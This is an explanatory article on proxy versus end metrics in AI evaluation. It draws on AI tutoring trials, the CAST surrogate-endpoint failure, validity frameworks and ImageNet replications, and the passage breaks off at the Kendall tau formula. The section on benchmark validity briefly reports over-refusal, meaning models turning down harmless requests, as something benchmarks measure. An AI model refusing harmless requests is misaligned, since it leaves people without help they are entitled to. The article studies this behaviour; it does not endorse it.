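# Proxy metrics and end metrics in AI evaluation: why benchmarks stand in for real performance and when they mislead

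## What are proxy metrics and end metrics, and why does AI evaluation rely on proxies?

AI evaluation measures what artificial intelligence systems can do and how well they do it. Much of what developers publish about a new system consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. It might contain several hundred mathematics problems, with the percentage solved as the score. Few readers of such a score care about those particular problems. A head teacher wants to know whether pupils will learn, and a hospital manager whether patients will get correct advice.

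An end metric measures, as directly as possible, the outcome a decision-maker wants to improve. A proxy metric is a cheaper or faster measure used in its place. Benchmark scores are nearly always proxy metrics, but not all proxy metrics are benchmark scores. For example, the minutes that pupils spend in a learning app could serve as a proxy for how much they learn.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the reliance on benchmarks to DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. DARPA had funded research on machine translation and vision that achieved little of what it promised. In the late 1980s, it began to set narrower, precisely stated tasks. It gave researchers public data to build on and judged them by their performance on data they had not seen. The modern benchmark combines this approach with a public leaderboard. The approach let funders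 see whether anything was improving, and it has since become the main way the field evaluates its models.

### One tutor, five measures

Suppose a company has built an AI tutor, a language model that teaches school mathematics by chat. It could measure the tutor in at least five ways, which can be ordered from the cheapest to the one closest to what a school wants.

At the bottom is prediction error on held-out text, meaning text that the model did not train on. A language model works by predicting the next word, or piece of a word. The developer looks up the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next, and averages the penalties over all n words:

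error = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

A word that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.69, and a word that it gave a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. If the text is a large random sample, the average penalty is a good estimate of the model's error on all text of that kind. The measurement needs no people and no new material, so a developer can repeat it throughout training. But it leaves out nearly everything about teaching, so a model could score very well by predicting the transcripts of bad tutors.

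Next, the developer can run a question benchmark, which gives the tutor a few thousand problems to solve or pupils' mistakes to explain. A program can check short answers; for explanations, developers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another system's output. Once someone has written the questions, each run takes some computing and perhaps a few hours. The test still involves no pupils, and solving problems is a different skill from teaching, since a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer where a good tutor would often hold it back. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 88 studies, cites MathTutorBench, a benchmark on which models that solve problems better do not necessarily teach better.

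The company can test its tutor with a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person, here a twelve-year-old stuck on fractions, and count how often the "pupil" ends up with the right answer. It can run thousands of these conversations overnight, paying only for the computing. The weakness is that the simulated pupil may not behave like a real child. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took real mathematics chats between tutors and middle-school pupils, had models write the pupil's next message, and compared it with what the pupil had written. Where the real pupil made a mistake, GPT-4.1, simply told to behave like a student, made the same mistake about 2% of the time. The best of the models trained on real pupils' messages did so about 8% of the time. Matching the exact mistake is a severe test, and newer models may do better,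 but a tutor that practises on the wrong mistakes may be poorly prepared for real pupils.

A simulated pupil also always turns up and replies, which real pupils may not do. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education charity Khan Academy. Although 96% of students tried it at least once, the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised.

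A test that real pupils sit a week later, without the tutor's help, is a measure that a school would recognise. The company can run it as an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the results. The delay matters because pupils' work during a lesson can mislead about how much they have learned. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, half the groups with access to AI and half without. Students with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. The few who had the AI do the writing handed in better-rated essays on the day, but the essays they wrote unaided the following week showed no such advantage.

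Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between practice performance and later test results in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students. Some students had to satisfy a mastery rule to move on through the exercises. More of these students reached three correct answers in a row, so a team that tracked only those streaks would have judged the rule a success. But the rule did not by itself improve their results on a test a week later.

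What the pupil retains after a year is the measure closest to the end goal. Its main drawback is the wait, because families move and the company will have replaced the tutor several times by then. The results can also be disappointing. WestEd's *An Evaluation of the Air Tutors Program* (2026) compared students with matched peers on a state mathematics test one year after an intensive tutoring programme had ended, and found no measurable difference, even among those who had received at least 24 hours of tuition. Even this measure omits things such as whether the pupil now likes mathematics or can use it outside a test.

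Few studies measure learning itself. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 76 had evidence on the quality of the teaching or something stronger, 10 measured learning in real people, and only one measured delayed retention or the transfer of learning to new material. Some of the others set out only to build a better simulated pupil or a better judge, so measuring learning was not their aim.

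### Why developers use the lower rungs

AI evaluation relies on proxies most obviously because end metrics are expensive to measure. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) tested AI tutors in a trial with 2,383 students. Each student took a test modelled on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or an unrelated video, and then took a second test of the same kind. Students received $50 per session, which comes to about $123,000 for the 2,469 sessions analysed, excluding the cost of the human tutors and of writing the tests. The computing for each AI session cost between 7 cents and $21, depending on the model.

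End metrics can also take months to measure, which is too slow for an engineer who has to pick one of twenty versions of a system by Friday. The StudentBench sessions took two months, and when the results came out in September 2026 they already lacked several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Northcutt and colleagues say they didn't follow students for longer partly because the tutors would have been out of date before the findings appeared. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a five-month course in ten Taipei high schools, where choosing practice problems adaptively raised unassisted exam results by 0.15 standard deviations.

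Noise is probably as important as cost, though it gets less attention. People vary widely in how much they learn in an hour. The equivalence margins in StudentBench imply a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points in individual gains. With that spread and the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial needs roughly 1,050 students per tutor to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points (somewhat fewer if the analysis adjusts for starting scores). StudentBench had around 160 sessions per tutor, and learning gains did not differ significantly among its twelve AI tutors (p = 0.755). By contrast, the score on a benchmark of 10,000 independent questions has a standard error of at most half a percentage point.

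Northcutt and colleagues also had 51 expert tutors compare the AI systems' lesson plans in pairs, and those judgements clearly separated most of the systems. The plans that experts preferred may produce more learning, with the student trial too small to detect it. Or the differences that experts see on paper may matter little to a student in a one-hour session. We can't tell which from these data, so the less noisy measure is not clearly the better guide to learning.

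Proxy measurements are also easier to repeat. A developer can test several tutors on a simulated pupil by resetting it to the same state each time, which is impossible with a real child. Real pupils also drop out. In the trial that *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes, 929 students of GCSE science, the exam course for English 16-year-olds, took the first test and 644 took the last. The group without the AI tutor lost more students, which may have biased the result. And because a benchmark's tasks and scoring stay fixed, two laboratories can compare their systems on it without coordinating, whereas a school trial in Taipei and one in Tennessee have different pupils, lessons and exams.

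The last reason to rely on proxies is that a trial can harm the people in it. Northcutt and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI help without guardrails improved students' mathematics practice but lowered their later unaided performance. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested a tutor on 165 pupils in five British secondary schools, and human tutors checked every message before it was sent. They approved about three quarters of the messages with trivial edits or none. This precaution was sensible, but it meant the trial measured the AI and its supervisors together. Benchmarks are useful here because a tutor that gets its arithmetic wrong on one should never reach a classroom.

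### Whose end metric?

Whether a measure is an end metric depends on the decision being made and on whose interests count in it. The tutoring company may care most about renewed subscriptions, while the head teacher wants good exam results for the money and the pupil wants to pass without giving up every evening. These goals can conflict. For example, time spent in the app may be close to an end metric for the company, but it uses up the pupil's free time.

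In StudentBench, for example, Gemma 4 31B was the cheapest tutor, at about half a cent per percentage point of improvement, against $4.81 for a human tutor at $75 an hour. For a family that could never pay $75 an hour, learning per dollar is close to what matters. A family with money to spare and a child who is weak in verbal reasoning would look only at the gain, and could reasonably choose human tutoring, which had the highest average gain in the verbal section.

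Most end metrics in use are themselves partial proxies. A GRE score matters because graduate schools use it to predict how applicants will do on the course. A retention test after a year samples a few dozen questions from everything the pupil might remember. Medicine similarly uses surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure in place of survival. So the practical question about a measure is usually how directly it measures the outcome of interest and whether the two change together. They may stop changing together once developers optimise for the measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

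### Ranking, level and named abilities

People use benchmark scores to support different claims: that one system is better than another (a ranking), that a system is good to a certain degree (a level), or that it has a named ability, such as "reasoning" or "teaching".

A benchmark can rank AI systems correctly even when its scores misstate how well they perform in real use. Suppose a benchmark asks two AI tutors to explain 100 common mistakes with fractions, and a judge model accepts or rejects each explanation. A school later tries both AI tutors and a human tutor, and tests the pupils on fractions after a week.

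| | Explanations accepted | Pupils' test score a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 90% | 55% |
| Tutor B | 80% | 48% |
| Human tutor | not tested | 60% |

The benchmark ranks A above B, and so do the pupils' results. A school that has already decided to buy one of the two can therefore use the benchmark to choose. But a reader who expects pupils to master 90% or 80% of the material overestimates both tutors by more than thirty points. A school that dismissed its human tutor because of the 90% score would get worse results.

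When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures, models did 11 to 14% worse but their order stayed the same, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka. In the essay *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford compares a ranking to a compass, which only has to point in a useful direction, and the level of a score to a certificate, which has to justify trust. On this account, much of the quarrel over benchmarks is a misunderstanding, because researchers are defending rankings while policy people are attacking the use of scores as certificates. A developer misled by a bad ranking wastes a training run, but when a school trusts a misleading score, the harm falls on its pupils. Koyejo adds that a ranking needs evidence of its own, because the order as well as the scores can change when developers train towards a test to different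 degrees.

The claim that a system has a named ability needs still more evidence. It depends on construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Northcutt and colleagues scored tutoring transcripts for what they call conversational pedagogy, using six automatic rules drawn from research on teaching, such as whether the tutor asked for explanations or invited the student to try a problem early on. Claude Opus 5 scored highest of any tutor but came tenth of the twelve AI tutors on learning gain, though the differences in gain were within the noise. The expert human tutors scored lowest, yet their students gained about as much as the AI tutors' students did. The rules may work poorly on speech, since the humans taught by video call and the AI systems by typed chat, and Northcutt and colleagues note that they did not validate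 the rules as predictors of learning. Still, treating the score as a measure of teaching ability would mean ranking the human experts last, despite their students' gains.

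## When is one measure a valid substitute for another?

Medicine worked on this question before AI evaluation did, because trials that count deaths are slow and expensive. Researchers often relied on surrogate endpoints instead of deaths, and in the late 1980s one of these surrogates failed badly.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Those with frequent extra beats have a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats and therefore seemed likely to save lives.

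The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set out to test this. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry record, a pilot study of 500 patients began in 1982. It showed that researchers could recruit such patients and adjust their doses, but was too small to detect an effect on deaths. The full trial opened in June 1987 at 27 centres. Researchers planned to randomly assign 4,400 patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo.

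Before randomising patients, the investigators gave them the drugs openly and used a portable heart monitor to see whether their extra beats subsided. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that, by 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had started on the drugs and only the 1,727 who responded (75%) had been randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo. So a drug had already worked, judging by the surrogate, for every patient in the comparison.

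Over the next ten months, on average, the patients on encainide or flecainide died more often than those on the placebo.

| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on encainide and flecainide as on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, and the investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) gave the final count as 63 deaths among 755 treated patients and 26 among 743 on placebo. The investigators continued testing moricizine until August 1991, when they stopped that part of the trial early too because of excess deaths. They could not explain why encainide and flecainide had raised mortality.

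In the trial's patients, the extra beats predicted death and the drugs suppressed them, but people were wrong to conclude that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths.

### Prentice's criteria

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice formally defined a surrogate: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. This is stricter than requiring a strong correlation with the true outcome, which is what other statisticians had mostly asked for.

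Prentice turned this definition into two conditions that researchers can check against data. Let T be the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome. Prentice wrote the conditions in terms of rates of events over time, but for an outcome that researchers record once they come to this:

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) is the probability of the outcome once we know the surrogate. The upper line requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome. For example, a patient's heart rhythm should change our estimate of the risk of death. The lower line requires that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment adds no information about the outcome. In effect, the treatment can influence the outcome only through the surrogate, so two patients with the same heart rhythm must face the same risk, even if only one takes the drug.

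Extra heartbeats met the upper condition but failed the lower one. If they had met both, and fewer extra beats had always meant less risk, the treated patients would have died less often than the others.

A surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may stand in for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol, which protect the heart in a different way. Similarly, practice scores might be a fair way to compare two AI tutors that differ only in how clearly they explain, but might mislead when one tutor gives answers away and the other withholds them.

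It is hard for one measure to qualify as a valid substitute for another. Prentice considered judging breast cancer screening by the number of "advanced" cancers instead of the number of deaths. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the cancers it left out carried almost no risk. But women with the diagnosis would also have to face the same risk whether or not they had been screened, and a broader definition makes that less likely. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the whole idea. He also cited a large prevention trial in which one group improved its blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in heart disease.

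It is also hard to show that the condition holds, because a trial would have to establish that the treatment adds no information at all, and a small trial may miss a real difference. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note this difficulty and add that the two conditions match Prentice's own definition only when the endpoints are binary, such as dead or alive.

### How a better proxy can come with a worse outcome

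Statisticians call the pattern in the heart trial the surrogate paradox. *Criteria for surrogate end points* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal definitions in the literature.

A treatment can improve a surrogate measure yet worsen the outcome it stands in for, a problem known as the surrogate paradox. In 2013 the biostatistician Tyler VanderWeele described how this can happen. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists the ways as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate: whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, whether something else might explain why the surrogate and outcome move together, and whether the treatment might change the surrogate in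 different people from those whose outcome depends on it.

Harm that bypasses the proxy is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a company measures its AI tutor by pupils' practice scores, and each extra point in practice adds 0.5 points to a later test. The company changes the tutor so that it shows the full solution as soon as a pupil hesitates. Practice scores rise by 1 point. But pupils now do less of the thinking themselves, which costs them 0.8 points on the test however well they did in practice. The total effect is:

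change in test score = 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3

Pupils do better in practice and worse on the test. A comparison with three existing tutors shows that the company would not have foreseen this from its past data.

| | Practice score | Later test score |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 2 | 1.0 |
| Tutor B | 4 | 2.0 |
| Tutor C | 6 | 3.0 |
| Tutor C after the change | 7 | 2.7 |

Practice and test scores correlate perfectly across tutors A, B and C. The correlation is still 0.94 with the changed tutor included, which most people would take as excellent support for the proxy. The change would have had to raise practice scores by 1.6 points to break even.

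A measure can also mislead when it shares a common cause with the outcome. Pupils with a quiet place to work may finish more exercises and also do better in tests. If the company then makes the exercises easier to finish, pupils complete more of them but don't learn more. If the easier exercises also waste time, pupils learn less. Prentice's conditions offer limited protection here, because the statistical model behind them leaves out common causes, as *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains.

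The averages can also hide differences between people. Suppose a change raises practice scores by 5 points for 80% of pupils, but their test scores stay the same because they already know the material. For the other 20%, it lowers both practice and test scores by 5 points. The average practice score rises by 3 points, while the average test score falls by 1.

A correlation across existing systems does not show that a change which raises the proxy will also raise the outcome. The correlation can still help a school choose among tutors A, B and C as they are. The developer of tutor C has a harder question, which is whether a version that does not exist yet will improve the outcome. Adding measures to the proxy may help, because a harm that does not show up in one measure may show up in another. Economists sometimes combine several short-term measures into one forecast in this way.

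### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Medical statisticians evaluate a surrogate both within a single trial and across many trials. Within a trial, they ask whether the surrogate accounts for the treatment's effect on patients, as Prentice required. Across trials, they ask whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this distinction to AI products and proves that a proxy can pass either test and completely fail the other.

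Suppose a company makes many changes to its tutor that affect pupils only by making lessons longer. Some changes fill the extra minutes with useful practice, and others with repetition that tires pupils out. Within each experiment, lesson length may account for the whole effect on the test, but the company still couldn't use it to predict whether the next change will help. Conversely, the company's changes might always raise a benchmark score and pupils' results by the same amount, even though the two are unrelated in individual pupils. The benchmark would then be a good guide to changes of that sort, even though it would fail Prentice's test.

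Schultzberg, who works at the streaming company Spotify, argues that a developer deciding whether to release a change needs evidence on whether, across changes, an improvement in the score predicts an improvement for users. Developers usually check instead that a judge model agrees with people about individual answers, or that a benchmark ranks different models in the same order as people do, and neither check provides that evidence.

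Developers often cannot run Prentice's test on an AI benchmark because they lack measurements of both the proxy and the outcome for the same person or other unit. In the heart trial, the investigators recorded each patient's heart rhythm and survival. A benchmark scores a model's answers to stored questions, whereas the outcome concerns users who have never seen those questions.

Evidence that one measure can stand in for another can also go out of date. Encainide was the same molecule in 1989 as in 1987, so evidence about it stayed relevant, but an AI tutor can go out of date within months. Past results are a guide only if the next change resembles earlier ones, which Schultzberg calls the strongest assumption in the method. A record of small changes to a tutor's instructions may be little help in predicting the effect of replacing the underlying model. And if a company starts releasing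 changes based on benchmark results alone, it stops collecting outcomes for those changes, so it might not notice when the benchmark stops predicting them.

A software company with many users can run randomised comparisons continually, whereas heart researchers waited about seven years from the start of the arrhythmia pilot study for the first result on deaths. Schultzberg's worked example assumes a record of 200 past changes. If the outcome shows up within days, as a resolved support request does, a developer could have far more evidence about a proxy than medicine has about most surrogates. This advantage mostly disappears for slow outcomes, such as what a pupil remembers after a year.

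### Kinds of validity

Medical trials can count deaths, but many claims about AI concern something that nobody can observe directly, such as a model's ability to "reason". Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence and personality, so their methods are more useful here than those of medical trials.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adapts these methods to AI. It distinguishes a criterion, which is directly measurable, from a construct, which is an abstract quality. Accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. The paper's main example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. One might infer from its score that the system can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, or that it reasons about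 mathematics as well as a human expert. The inference about reasoning goes much further beyond what the score measures.

| Kind of validity | General question | Question about the Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Do the problems cover enough of what reasoning involves? |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an accepted standard? | Do high scorers also do well on other tests of reasoning, such as common sense? |
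| Predictive (a form of criterion validity) | Do the scores forecast a later outcome? | Do high scorers turn out to be more useful to a working engineer? |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality? | Do the problems capture all the components of reasoning, and nothing else? |
| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Does the system also solve textbook problems in other formats? |
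| Consequential | What happens when people use the test? | Does the pursuit of Olympiad scores lead researchers to neglect other kinds of reasoning? |

The claim about textbook questions is easier to check. Researchers can give several systems both sets of problems and see whether the Olympiad scores predict the textbook scores, without having to define reasoning. To check the claim about expert reasoning, they would need a definition, a range of tests whose results should agree with one another, and other tests whose results should not agree with those. Salaudeen and colleagues also want a map of how AI systems' supposed abilities relate to each other and to things people can observe. Psychologists have such maps for human intelligence, but AI research has none.

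The same benchmark can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Salaudeen and colleagues quote this and apply it to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which a developer had presented as a measure of "graduate-level reasoning". If the claim is only that a model can answer questions of this type, the main things to check are that the questions cover the subjects and that the result holds up elsewhere. A GPQA score alone isn't enough evidence for a claim about general reasoning.

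Predictive validity is usually the most important kind of validity for choosing between products. Kim and Yoon (2025) compared models' scores on exam-style medical benchmarks with 702 evaluations of clinical performance, covering 85 language models, and found a correlation of 0.59. The benchmarks correlated considerably more strongly with one another, so checking a new medical benchmark only against existing ones could make it look more valid than it is. Predictive validity corresponds to Prentice's requirement that the surrogate carry information about the outcome, but it does not establish the harder requirement that a change to the system affect the outcome only through the surrogate.

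Making a benchmark more realistic fixes some failures of validity but not others. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two kinds using data from a trial of medical advice. Given complete descriptions by doctors, language models named the right condition 95% of the time. Accuracy fell to 83% with descriptions written by patients, and to 64% when the information came out over a conversation. A better benchmark could include both difficulties. But when members of the public used the models and decided for themselves, they were right only 34% of the time. Raman and colleagues attribute this last 30-point drop to what people do with the advice, which a benchmark without people cannot measure. The split is approximate, because the size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes are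 made, and the last drop also includes the effects of any other differences between the tests and the trial.

### How benchmark designers handle validity

*Measuring what Matters*, the review from which the earlier definition of construct validity came, shows how much of this evidence benchmark designers provide. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then removed papers that were clearly unsuitable. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

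*Measuring what Matters* reports that 78% of these papers defined what they set out to measure. Nearly half of those definitions concerned contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from readily available data, and a further 27% took some of them from such data. Convenient questions can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good result is weak evidence that a model can calculate with awkward numbers.

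Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the tasks reflected real programming. About 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. This figure matters most to anyone using a score as a proxy, but even these comparisons may not involve the outcome that a user cares about.

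These counts exclude benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some that developers rely on heavily. Most papers in the review had one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The broad pattern probably holds, but a difference of a few percentage points is weak evidence.

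A benchmark's validity also doesn't depend on whether its paper argues for it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested validity directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped by the quality each was supposed to measure, such as knowledge, reasoning or bias. If the benchmarks measure those qualities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in similar orders (convergent validity) and agree less closely with a benchmark of something else (discriminant validity).

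Desai and colleagues set aside eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably, and found that the labels on the rest often meant less than they appeared to. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. One explanation is that a general ability raises a model's score on nearly everything, an effect the comparison did not remove. Benchmarks of safety qualities such as bias and refusal often disagreed with others under the same label. They may be bad tests, or "bias" may cover several different things.

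In a comparison of benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did. The effect was strongest for benchmarks scored by a judge model, so some of their agreement may come from how judge models grade.

The clearest mismatch involved BBQ, a well-known benchmark of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. A company could therefore improve its published bias score by making its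 model better at reasoning, without making it less biased.

The evidence supported other labels. Over-refusal benchmarks measure how often a model turns down harmless requests. Designers created them because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on an ordinary refusal test. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, as one would expect if the two sets of benchmarks measure different things.

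## Do benchmark scores predict how models perform on other tests?

The best evidence that benchmark scores predict results on other tests comes from image recognition. Researchers competed for years on a few public test sets, and others then checked whether the scores held up on new pictures.

### The ImageNet record

ImageNet tests whether a program can name the object in a photograph. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same pictures for almost ten years. Many suspected that the models had learned the quirks of those pictures and would do worse on others.

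Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by making the test again. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Paid online workers checked the labels under the original instructions, and the researchers sampled 10,000 pictures from those that passed. They then ran more than sixty models on the old and new pictures. These are five of them:

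| Model | Accuracy on old pictures | Accuracy on new pictures | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The models' scores fell a long way, but their ranking hardly changed. Under a more lenient rule, which accepts the right label anywhere in a model's top five guesses, the best model's score dropped from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

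Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = adaptation to the old pictures + difference in difficulty + chance

With 10,000 pictures, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, which is evidence against adaptation, because their designers had had the longest time to tune them against the old pictures. Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures came with 1.1 extra points on the new ones. The figure was 1.7 for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that the researchers rebuilt in the same way. The remaining explanation is that the new pictures were harder. When the researchers used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. A subtle difference in how people picked the photographs therefore changed scores by more than ten points,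 which is a good reason to distrust any claim that a model has reached "human level" on such a test.

The new pictures came from the same source as the old ones, so this was a fairly easy test. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019) tested 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, on 12 other image datasets that had between 2,040 and 75,750 training pictures each. They retrained all 16 networks themselves under matched settings, so that differences in training methods would not decide the result. They then tested each network in three ways: freezing it and training a simple classifier on top, continuing to train the whole network, and training the same design from scratch. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet generally did better on the new datasets too.

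The most demanding test used ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible while matching its size. It has different categories and noisy images crawled from the web. Researchers trained the main model architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Olawale Salaudeen, who helped create ImageNot and led the work on kinds of validity described earlier, explains the result in the lecture slides *What Benchmarks Really Measure*. According to Salaudeen, a test far from any real use can still show which way of building a classifier is better, but not whether a particular model is good enough for some job. This distinction is close to Koyejo's between compass and certificate.

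### Why years of reuse did so little harm

Statisticians had good reason to advise keeping a test set locked away. For example, a test might have 10,000 true-or-false questions and report only a total score. Without reading the questions, someone fills in 1,000 answer sheets by tossing coins and submits them all. Each sheet will score close to 50%. They then reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and combine all 1,000 sheets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 60%.

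Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet despite advice against it. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has spent years asking why this didn't end badly, and published a book on the subject in 2026. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

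Part of the answer is that the competing models were very alike. ImageNet models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, much more often than their accuracy alone would suggest. Testing a thousand similar models is therefore much less risky than testing a thousand unrelated ones, as in the coin-tossing example. Researchers' habits also helped. Hardt and Avrim Blum have argued that people who check only whether a new model beats the previous best learn too little about the test set to adapt to it much.

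Hardt also writes, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay announcing the book, that accuracy figures fail to carry over even between similar datasets, while rankings do so "to a surprising degree". He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. This helps explain some practices that might otherwise look odd. For example, the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that when labellers are unreliable, a benchmark designer does best to collect just one label per picture, even though some labels will be wrong. Wrong labels distort every model's score, but the ranking stays the same if they affect the models about equally.

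None of this guarantees that benchmark scores will predict how models perform on other tests. Hardt writes that the field got away with neglecting the theory "mostly by sheer luck" and might not be as lucky again.

### What changed with language models

ImageNet came with its own training pictures, so a higher score usually meant a better design. Language models train on huge web crawls plus whatever else their developers add, and few developers disclose the full mixture. One model may have trained on thousands of questions like those in a benchmark while another has seen hardly any, so their scores reflect both ability and preparation. Hardt compares this to an exam in which a weaker student has crammed and a stronger one hasn't.

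Language models also do many tasks, so developers often combine many benchmarks into one ranking, which makes the order less stable. If model A beats model B on three of five benchmarks and loses on the other two, A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Adding a weaker model, C, can reverse that order. If C comes last on the three benchmarks that A wins and second on the other two, behind B but ahead of A, then A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular combined benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way. Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, but gives more weight to benchmarks with widely spread scores.

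### Giving every model the same preparation

If unequal preparation is the problem, researchers can try to equalise it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* for 61 models and 24 benchmarks, on subjects from grammar to medicine. Each benchmark had at least 1,000 training examples. For each benchmark, the researchers briefly trained every model on those examples, making five passes at each of three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. This produced 1,464 trained models. They then compared the test rankings after this training with those of the original models.

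They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ (tau):

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

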